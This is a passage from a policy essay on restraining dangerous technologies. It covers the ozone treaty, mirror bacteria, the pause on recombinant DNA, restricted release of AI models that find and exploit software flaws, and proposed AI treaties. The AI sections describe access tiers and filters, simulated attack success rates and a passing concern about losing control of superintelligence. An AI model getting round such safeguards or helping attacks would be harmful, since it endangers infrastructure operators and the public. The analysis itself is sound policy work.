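Sceptics say the treaty succeeded because CFCs were unusually easy to give up. A few chemical companies made most of them, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. These companies could sell the substitutes instead. Some customers also saved money by switching. The Canadian electronics firm Northern Telecom spent about $1 million replacing the CFC it used to clean circuit boards and saved about $4 million.

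The United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, also had a strong reason to act whatever other countries did. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol's original cuts, which only halved CFC consumption, would cost the country about $21 billion. The agency put the health benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at over $1 trillion even if America made the cuts alone. The payoff example above therefore describes smaller countries better than it describes the United States. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries would have made most of their late-1980s cuts without a treaty.

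This explains the first cuts by rich countries better than the later phase-out everywhere else. Most poorer countries had more urgent problems than skin cancer, and without the fund they had little reason to pay for new factories. Some of the substitutes were also not ready in 1987. DuPont had largely stopped researching them around 1980, when regulation seemed less likely, and resumed when regulation became likely again. A firm date for ending CFC sales gave companies a market for substitutes that was worth investing in, so the low cost of switching was partly a result of the treaty.

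The sceptical reading is more convincing for weapons. A harmless refrigerant serves refrigerator buyers just as well, but no harmless substitute can give a government the destructive power it wants from a nuclear weapon. The ozone treaty could also work despite some cheating. Several years of illegal CFC-11 production probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly, whereas one hidden stock of smallpox could be enough for a catastrophe.

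Weapons are also harder to detect. A stored nuclear bomb or a sealed vial of anthrax releases nothing that a distant station could measure. Nuclear explosions do leave traces in the air, and the United States discovered the first Soviet test in 1949 by using aircraft to collect radioactive dust.

Trade bans can still put pressure on a government that values commerce more than the weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses them, and its membership is nearly universal. In the payoff example, once the other nine countries have joined, the ban is enough to bring in the tenth if it would lose less than 11 by giving up the technology. A government that believes its survival depends on a weapon might put that loss at 50, and it would stay out. North Korea has remained outside the chemical ban and kept its nuclear weapons despite sanctions much broader than anything in the Montreal Protocol.

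## Mirror bacteria: restraint before the technology exists

The Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that companies were already selling, whereas nobody has yet made a mirror bacterium. Some of the scientists who once hoped to make one now want to prevent anyone from doing so.

### A reversed microbe

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms. Like left and right gloves, the two forms have the same parts but can't be rotated to match. Chemists call this property handedness, or chirality. Life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each molecule. For example, the amino acids that make up proteins are left-handed, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed.

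Biological molecules recognise one another largely by shape, so mirroring one changes what it can do. Mirror-image glucose, for example, tastes sweet but provides no calories because the body's enzymes cannot break it down (Zhu, 2025).

A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of mirror-image molecules. Evolution could not produce one, because it works in small steps and every molecule would have to be reversed at once. For more than thirty years, chemists have made individual mirror molecules, which cannot multiply as a bacterium can. Researchers are developing dozens of them as drugs, partly because they last longer in the body.

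In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued that a mirror bacterium could escape much of the immune system. Immune cells use receptors that fit particular molecules to detect bacteria, and those receptors might not fit the mirror versions. Immune cells also cut a germ's proteins into fragments and display them, which helps start antibody production. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably lead to antibodies.

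Timothy Hand, an immunologist who helped write the article, was not worried at first, because the body can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind when he looked at the steps that come before the body makes them, according to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026).

Outside the body, viruses and microscopic predators limit ordinary bacteria populations. The viruses could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many of the predators might be unable to eat it. Adamala and colleagues "cannot rule out" a mirror bacterium that spreads through many ecosystems and causes lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They do not estimate how likely this is.

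A few existing antibiotics might work against mirror bacteria, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), and researchers could develop others. Doctors could give these drugs to patients, but nobody could treat every forest and fishery.

Adamala and colleagues judged that the ability to make mirror life was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. Two of them give a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) reports estimates of up to 50 years.

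### How the enthusiasts changed their minds

A few scientists had mentioned the danger long before. In 1992, after one team reported the first mirror protein, chemists at Purdue University pointed out that an escaped mirror organism would be immune to attack by normal life. No one studied the risk seriously because it seemed too remote.

In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Mirror bacteria were one of their favourites. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist attended. The NSF funded early work, and Chinese and German agencies also paid for research in mirror biology.

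Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who also tested DNA suppliers, began investigating the danger with money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In February 2022 he described his worries to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, who could not find one either.

Through late 2023 and early 2024, a growing group of experts tried to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. One of them was Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the NSF's first grant for research on mirror cells. ZME Science reports that she has since stopped her own research on them.

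These scientists had years of work to lose, which makes their warning more credible than one from an outsider. Their failure to disprove the danger is weaker evidence, because experts who found the idea unconvincing had less reason to join the group.

### What anyone has adopted

"Confronting risks of mirror life", a 2024 article with 38 authors, recommended that nobody be allowed to pursue research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. It also asked funders to make clear that they would not pay for such research. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large charitable funders agreed. UNESCO, the UN's agency for science and culture, recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells.

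Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for "red lines" and suggested a global forum to define them. WHO offers governments a framework for judging risky research but has not made a rule. None of these measures binds laboratories, although a foundation can withhold its own funding.

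The official statements also add little independent evidence of danger. WHO draws heavily on the 2024 article. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, held a workshop on mirror biology at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit co-founded by some of the scientists who raised the alarm.

Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall are more surprising allies, because they have defended experiments that make viruses more dangerous. According to Wain-Hobson's *More tedium to call out*, they concluded in June 2026 that making mirror organisms fails the test they apply to those virus experiments.

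The only binding measure among these is the US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, which bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, as under the DNA screening policy. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported that the policy would take effect in mid-November. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue all their guidance.

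The policy mentions mirror organisms only in footnotes, as an example of "dangerous gain-of-function" research, and names none of the components that would be made before a whole organism. It strongly encourages but does not require laboratories without federal money to adopt similar checks. The government acknowledges that stopping all such research would take a new law. The lack of legislation also weakens its rules on DNA screening.

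The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs according to their intended use, so it already forbids its members to make a mirror bacterium as a weapon but does not prohibit a scientist from making one out of curiosity.

### The critics' case

Zhu first objects that mirror life is too far away to justify limits on basic research. His group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest single chain reported by 2025. A bacterium has hundreds to thousands of different components, and nobody has assembled even an ordinary self-copying cell from its parts. He compares restricting research now to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity.

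Critics also think the danger may be smaller than the 2024 article suggests. Bacteria carry sugar chains called glycans. These occur in nature in both left-handed and right-handed forms, and the immune system can recognise both, so a mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than tests on mirror proteins suggest. British government science advisers say that reversed molecules could also make it harder for a bacterium to infect cells. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas told Ornes that mirror life is "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, though he wants it studied further.

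Adamala and colleagues reply that a mirror bacterium might not need special tools to invade a body. Ordinary bacteria regularly slip through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system kills them. If it could not kill mirror bacteria, they might keep growing.

A direct test would require making the organism. But both sides support experiments on how the immune system reacts to individual mirror molecules, and these could show how much the glycans matter.

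Esvelt argues that no economic benefit could justify risking humanity's whole future. Taken alone, this argument would rule out far too much research, since, as Zhu points out, people can imagine a remote catastrophe from almost any line of work. It is more persuasive here because giving up mirror bacteria seems to sacrifice little. Their main suggested use is making mirror molecules for drugs, and WHO thinks chemical methods could supply enough of these. Limits that also covered the molecules would sacrifice much more.

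### Where to draw the line

Proponents of a ban on mirror bacteria mostly don't want to restrict mirror-image molecules. Adamala and colleagues recommend no new restrictions on mirror-image drugs, and they want most research on synthetic cells to continue. They would forbid making mirror bacteria, as well as the earlier steps of making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They also suggest monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA, much as suppliers screen orders for ordinary DNA.

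The hardest disagreement is about the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that make proteins, and a mirror version could make mirror proteins far more efficiently than chemists can. Adamala would draw the line there, because she thinks getting from a mirror ribosome to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu, who has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016, expects it to speed up drug discovery and thinks an enormous gap separates a mirror ribosome from a mirror organism. He has a stake in the answer, but he also knows the practical difficulties better than almost anyone.

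Zhu would rather wait until somebody assembles an ordinary self-copying cell from its parts. He believes governments would still have time then to write rules against harmful mirror organisms. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) rejects this approach because containment may be impossible once the first mirror organism exists. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* also reports RAND's view that there would be few reliable warning signs.

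A checkpoint would help only if the laboratory announced its success and governments then acted quickly. American officials took 18 months to replace an existing DNA screening framework. Governments could reduce the delay by drafting the law in advance. A ban on the organism and its complete genome would take almost nothing away from researchers today. Banning mirror ribosomes would be a real loss, so it needs better evidence on how close a ribosome would bring anyone to a living mirror cell.

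### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists had restrained themselves once before. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to give a common gut bacterium genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, but postponed the experiment after colleagues objected.

In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other put DNA from animal viruses into them. Other recombinant DNA research could continue.

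The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The historian Luis Campos told Ornes that the meeting was "incredibly messy and human", and that guidelines took shape only after lawyers mentioned liability. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules for the researchers it funded. These rules still prohibited the most dangerous experiments.

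The NIH began relaxing the rules in 1979 as evidence accumulated, and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. In 1977 specialists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of E. coli was very unlikely to accidentally become capable of causing an epidemic. NIH scientists had also put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the DNA in this form was far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. Congress considered several bills to extend the rules to private companies but passed none.

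Few laboratories had the technique in 1974, and most of them relied on government grants. The letter's signatories included leaders of the field. One of them, Stanley Cohen, supplied a loop of DNA that many other laboratories needed and asked recipients not to use it for certain risky experiments. No company was yet selling a product made with the technique, and nobody lost much from a short pause.

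Critics of limits on mirror biology can fairly point out that the fears about recombinant DNA in 1974 proved exaggerated. A permanent ban would have deprived the world of major benefits, including the insulin that bacteria have produced for patients since 1982. But biologists learned that the work was fairly safe by testing weakened organisms. Nobody can test a mirror bacterium without first making one, so a moratorium on mirror bacteria might never reach a natural end.

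Asilomar also did not stop the Soviet government from pursuing biological weapons. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was building up Biopreparat, its secret germ-weapons network, partly to exploit the techniques discussed there.

### What could undo the restraint

Mirror bacteria should be easier to give up than recombinant DNA was. BBC Science Focus reports that no research group is known to be trying to make them, although RAND notes that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell. The field is small and gets little money, according to *Biological risk from the mirror world*. No company would lose a product, and an army has little use for a germ that could infect its own soldiers and crops.

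The UN board warns that progress on mirror components could make a mirror organism cheaper to create and let more people attempt it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each capable laboratory has a 5 per cent chance of deciding that the danger is overstated and going ahead. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. With fifty, it is about 92 per cent. These figures apply only if each laboratory decides alone, so sharing evidence openly could lower the risk.

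Secrecy offers little protection. The Harvard geneticist George Church has said that "somebody who is sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. Glass is more worried about a respectable actor, such as a drug company that might promise to build mirror life safely by designing it so that it cannot live outside the laboratory. Adamala and colleagues think such safeguards could fail through evolution or human error, and that someone else could remove them fairly easily.

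A single dissenting government could also defeat the effort, either because it doubted the danger or because it thought it could control mirror life as a weapon. RAND therefore wants the United States to work openly with other scientific powers, especially China, where Zhu's laboratory is a leader in mirror molecules. Current American policy makes that harder, because the same document that bars federal money for mirror organisms also bars it for life-science research in "countries of concern". The executive order behind it gives China as an example.

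## AI systems that can find software flaws: limited release and faster repair

Unlike mirror bacteria, AI models that can find serious flaws in software already exist. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave their most capable ones to selected defenders first, hoping that the defenders would repair the flaws before criminals got similar models. This policy combines an access control with an investment in robustness. The restriction only delays criminals' access, so its value depends on how much people repair in the meantime.

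### From a mistake in the code to a repaired machine

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what its owner never intended, such as read other people's files. Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day if the program's developers do not know about it and so have not yet made a repair.

Finding such flaws used to take rare expertise. Specialists read the code line by line, or run tools that feed a program millions of odd inputs to see if it crashes. Both methods miss flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem.

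Someone then has to reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is, because many reports are wrong. If the flaw is real, the finder reports it privately to the program's maintainer, the person or group that looks after the code. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the custom is to publish the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. The deadline pushes the maintainer to fix the flaw, and withholding the details until then gives users time to update.

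The maintainer writes a patch, or corrected code, and checks that it doesn't break anything else. Volunteers maintain many important open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and fit this work around their jobs. Companies may have copied the faulty code into their own products, and each has to release an update too.

Whoever runs the machine is responsible for installing the patch. A web browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital may first need to check that an update works with its scanners. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Fifty-nine days later WannaCry, a malicious program that locked people's files and demanded payment, spread among computers whose owners had not installed the patch. It disrupted at least 81 of the 236 NHS trusts that run hospitals and other health services in England. A patch can increase the danger for people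 who delay, because attackers can study it to find the flaw.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It did not plan a general release. Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to examine their own systems and open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

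In June, Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

From August a much larger group could benefit from a successor, Claude Mythos 5, without using it directly. Business customers can have the model scan code they own and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they can't give it any other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that most of the risk comes from direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model towards an attack.

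In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels of access. The models it sells to the public block most security work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports how Claude Opus 5.5, one of those models, performed under each set of rules in 50 attempts at simulated cyber operations. The figure for Specialized Access comes from ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

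| Level of access | Who can get it | What it adds | Simulated operations completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Anyone | Reviewing code and fixing known flaws | None of 50 |
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, maintainers and some individual researchers | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software and confirming flaws | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test | 34 of 50 |
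| Specialized | A few organisations, vetted together with the US government | Tests of high-risk systems such as power grids | About 68% |

The filters clearly made a difference, but the test does not show how often they block legitimate defensive work or how well they resist someone trying to get around them. An applicant might also lie about who they are or have their password stolen.

### What OpenAI held back

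On 1 September OpenAI announced that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI assigns that level to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI planned to release Astra soon but to limit its most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It promised to give other defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. On 5 November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work. Selected customers of a stricter programme, Daybreak Red, got it first and may use it to test systems they have permission to attack. International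 Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* adds that requests must by default come from approved networks, and that OpenAI is backing a $1 billion scheme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services.

These companies also make money from the restricted product. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. A company that sells protection has a reason to emphasise the danger, though the danger may still be real.

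### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by October in its own scans of open-source software. More than 33,000 of the total were of high or critical severity. These are the company's figures, and the partners' total comes from only 33 reports by organisations that sorted their findings in different ways. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate could be too high if the partners that found the most flaws were the most likely to report.

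Repairs lagged far behind. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports just over 9,300 released patches, or about one for every 14 flaws.

The open-source scans show more clearly where the delay occurs, because Anthropic publishes a running count. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May figures for reports and patches in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

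| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, maintainers received more than six new reports for every flaw they fixed. The comparison is rough because Anthropic removed many duplicates from the November totals (*About this dashboard*, 2026). The company also misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement.

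Checking possible flaws delays reports to maintainers. By November, six outside security firms had reviewed only about one in six of the possible flaws. They confirmed 94 per cent of those as real, although that share includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. To speed up reporting, Anthropic sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without an outside check, often at the maintainers' request. This left the checking to maintainers, who were already overloaded. Some had asked the company in May to slow down.

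The experience of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, suggests that unchecked reports can waste maintainers' time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that 19 of the 34 reports he had examined were not vulnerabilities, and six were minor. New flaws may be unusually hard to find in curl, so other projects could get more useful reports.

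Organisations that control their own code can fix flaws faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers using a publicly available Claude model fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which suggests that much useful repair does not require a restricted model.

OpenAI's results raise the same problem of flaws being found faster than they can be repaired. Its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). They also used it to confirm 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The Linux search cost $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), or less than $1,300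 per flaw. OpenAI sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, which should save them some work. Accounts of the repairs differ. The Vanguard USA relays a report that the owners had patched everything, while Help Net Security mentions fixes for many of the Firefox flaws.

### What outsiders could check

Most of this evidence comes from companies describing their own products. An exception is the work of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to Anthropic, the institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its cyber ranges, which are simulations of attacks that take many steps. Because the institute designed these tests itself, the result is better evidence of dangerous ability than a company's benchmark. It does not show how many flaws real software has or whether anyone is fixing them. A simulation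 may also be easier to attack than a real network with staff watching for intruders.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. He and the institute could both be right, because carrying an attack through many steps is a different skill from spotting a mistake in code. Schneier has also complained that Anthropic asked people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic now publishes a ledger with a digital fingerprint of each finding, which lets outsiders check later that the company has not altered the details but does not prove that the finding was serious.

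Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, has made the most thorough outside count. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traces 442 entries in the main public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total. Garrity found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, 15 more than in September, while Anthropic's dashboard lists 629. Most details appear in the ledger only after the disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the difference.

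Garrity's count of catalogue entries probably understates what Glasswing did, because companies often fix flaws in their own systems without adding them to the catalogue. But the count shows that the project has made little visible difference to open-source software so far.

He also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws. That could mean the flaws were not very dangerous, or that defenders fixed the dangerous ones in time. Criminals use only a small share of all known flaws, so the figure does not show which explanation is correct.

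### How long the buffer lasts

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner describes the adaptation buffer as the time before a new capability spreads, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, and researchers can do so by forecasting the capability earlier.

For hacking, the buffer ends at the latest when an open-weight model matches the restricted one. If that takes four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have appeared between early August and early November 2026. The four-to-seven-month range includes the roughly six-month gap researchers see between American and Chinese models, but a gap measured on general tests may be a poor guide to hacking. Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months,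 some perhaps without safeguards.

Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. Verizon, an American telecoms company that studies data breaches, found in 2024 that organisations took about 55 days after a patch became available to fix half of the flaws on an official list of those attackers were already exploiting. About 8 per cent were still unfixed after a year. Adding the two periods gives about 69 days for half the repairs, well under four months. Organisations probably take longer to fix flaws that nobody is exploiting yet.

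Flaws in infrastructure take longer to repair because operators cannot easily stop a power station or a water plant to update its computers. In a 2017 study, Brandon Wang and colleagues followed more than 100,000 internet-connected industrial devices and found that fewer than 30 per cent had moved to a repaired version within 60 days of a flaw being announced. Some equipment runs for decades, and its manufacturer may no longer exist.

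The table below assumes that a maintainer takes two weeks to write the patch. The office figures use Verizon's measurements. The plant figures assume that operators install patches only during planned shutdowns, which are spread evenly over a one-year or two-year cycle. If the buffer lasts 122 days, for example, 108 days remain after the patch appears, so 30 per cent of plants with a yearly shutdown (108 ÷ 365) will have one in that time. The last two columns add a two-month wait before anyone verifies the flaw.

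| Where the flaw is | Fixed within 4 months | Fixed within 7 months | 4 months, with a two-month wait | 7 months, with a two-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office computers | More than half | More than half | Less than half | More than half |
| Plants that shut down every year | 30% | 55% | 13% | 38% |
| Plants that shut down every two years | 15% | 27% | 7% | 19% |

Even these figures may be optimistic, because they assume that a patch exists after two weeks, an average that presumably leaves out flaws not yet patched. Even if all 629 patches counted by November fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 per cent of those reports would still have had no patch after more than five months. Some of the reports were duplicates or mistakes, but the backlog is large enough that many real flaws probably stayed unpatched for longer than a seven-month buffer.

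Developers also have to search for flaws and repair them again each time a stronger model appears. Mozilla had already used Mythos Preview and other models to help repair Firefox when OpenAI's researchers found another 81 serious flaws. A program that passed a scan in April may therefore have flaws that a model available in November can find. Supporters of Glasswing can reply that each round removes real flaws, and that developers can use the same models to check new code before they release it. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

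### Restriction or resilience?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments should keep dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as they restrict access to nuclear material. They propose tracking advanced chips, protecting trained models from theft and building safeguards into the models that people use. They doubt that defences alone will be enough, partly because infrastructure can go unpatched for years.

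The repair figures support them on infrastructure, but also show how long a restriction would have to last. If some plants need several years to replace their old computers, attackers would have to go without a comparable model for that long. The limits on Mythos Preview were one company's choice and did not stop other companies from building and releasing a similar model.

Toner thinks a lasting restriction is unrealistic because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Regulators can restrict the most advanced models by focusing on a few huge data centres, but to restrict a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, they have to cover more people every year. She compares this to an imaginary world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less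 uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with enough soil.

She does support short delays, and Glasswing comes close to what she recommends. It gave defenders early access and led many of them to search their own code. But it paid mostly for finding flaws, when the shortage was of people to check and fix them. It began with $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations, and the additional $35 million that Anthropic announced in August for open-source security was also in credits. A model can help by drafting patches, but a volunteer still has to find the time to review them.

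In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put resilience first. They want societies to be able to absorb harm regardless of who causes it or which model they use, and they warn that confining AI to a few companies creates single points of failure. One such failure occurred in 2026, when an export-control order led Anthropic to disable its Mythos and Fable models for everyone, including people using them for defence. Security researchers have also complained, according to The Vanguard USA, that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails.

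Some of the best defences fit Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience approach, because they work even if nobody has patched a particular flaw. Examples include requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed records of network activity, both of which Anthropic recommends. However, this advice is old, and many hospitals and water companies have not followed it, often because they lack money and staff. Making resilience the goal does not provide that money or staff. Delaying wider release by a few months gives these organisations some chance to catch up, if governments pay for the work.

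In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage. If a gang planned to attack a hospital, police might avoid the attack by arresting the gang, a patch could defend against it, and backups of patient records would remedy some of the harm. AI companies have put most of their effort into defence, leaving a gap in the other kinds of measure. Remedies matter most for the plants that will not install a patch before the buffer ends. An operator who can run the pumps by hand can keep them going even if attackers strike before the patch is installed. Toner also suggests planning for recovery from large attacks.

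The two sides mostly agree about the short term. Toner has found that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of a year or two. The two sides still disagree about what to do after that. For software, the evidence supports a short restriction combined with much more spending on repair and recovery. A longer restriction would help the operators who are slowest to make repairs, but nobody has shown how to enforce one once open-weight models catch up. Toner admits that adaptation could also fail, especially if AI improves so fast that several new threats arrive at once.

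### Why biology is harder

A company can run a restricted model on its own code to find and permanently remove many of the flaws that an attacker would find later. Doctors cannot rewrite the human immune system in that way. A vaccine is the nearest equivalent to a patch, but even the first COVID-19 vaccine took longer than a seven-month buffer to develop and authorise, and health workers then had to vaccinate billions of people.

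Governments can invest in respirators and cleaner air before an attack, but factories have to make the equipment and builders have to install air systems one building at a time. Toner thinks the adaptation buffer for AI that helps novices create known pathogens has already begun. She suggests using the time for DNA screening, broad-spectrum drugs, stocks of protective equipment and disease monitoring, though she stresses that she is not an expert in biosecurity.

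The buffer may also last longer in biology, because a biological attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, whereas an attacker who downloads a capable hacking model can use it at once. Better models may make up for more of the missing skill than those in the Boston trial did, but they cannot supply the materials.

Restricting access should also hinder fewer honest users in biology than in cybersecurity. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need advanced cybersecurity tools. Far fewer laboratories need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, so a company could vet them more carefully and refuse almost everyone else. The case for keeping a capability restricted is therefore stronger in biology, where each extra month matters more because the defences take so long to build. Open-weight models would still make the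 restriction ineffective eventually.

Updates to DNA screening software, such as those that followed the test with AI-redesigned proteins, are one biological defence that can be downloaded. Like any patch, they work only where they are installed, so orders that go through suppliers who haven't installed them are not protected.

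## Proposed agreements on advanced AI

Anthropic and OpenAI can hold back their own models for a few months, but they cannot stop another developer from building something similar. Some researchers and politicians therefore want governments to limit the development of advanced AI. Governments have not agreed on any such limit, and much of the argument is about whether anyone could check that a rival was complying.

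### Why regulate AI instead of each danger?

The first reason is that AI could greatly speed up research. American officials took 18 months to replace their DNA screening rules. If AI made research ten times faster, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could, laboratories would make discoveries in that time that would previously have taken 15 years. Separate rules for each technology might then always come too late, while a limit on the AI doing the research would slow all the technologies at once.

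Some people also fear the AI systems themselves. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that a growing number of experts think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything.

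Competition makes it hard for anyone to slow down alone. A company that pauses loses customers, and a government that restrains its companies may fall behind a rival. Rivals might prefer to move more slowly if each could be sure that the other had slowed down too.

A treaty might be unnecessary if one country were far enough ahead. Scher and Thiergart suggest that strict chip controls and very strong security around trained models could preserve an American lead, letting the US government control the most advanced AI through domestic law, at least for a while. But Chinese models are only about six months behind American ones, which would not leave much time.

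### The case against a treaty

Sceptics doubt that anyone could enforce a treaty on AI. Companies train dangerous models on the same chips they use for harmless ones, and a country that cheated might gain a large military or economic advantage. A treaty that slowed only the countries that obeyed it could be worse than no treaty.

A freeze would also preserve the lead of whichever companies and countries were ahead when it began. India objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar grounds. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant in talks with American experts, warns that rules focused narrowly on restricting AI could widen technology gaps and make it harder for poorer countries to catch up. A treaty could offer those countries a share of AI's benefits, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology, but the leading companies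 would have to give up something valuable.

The third objection concerns those benefits. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's name for AI, and that it would not permit rules that destroyed the technology's potential.

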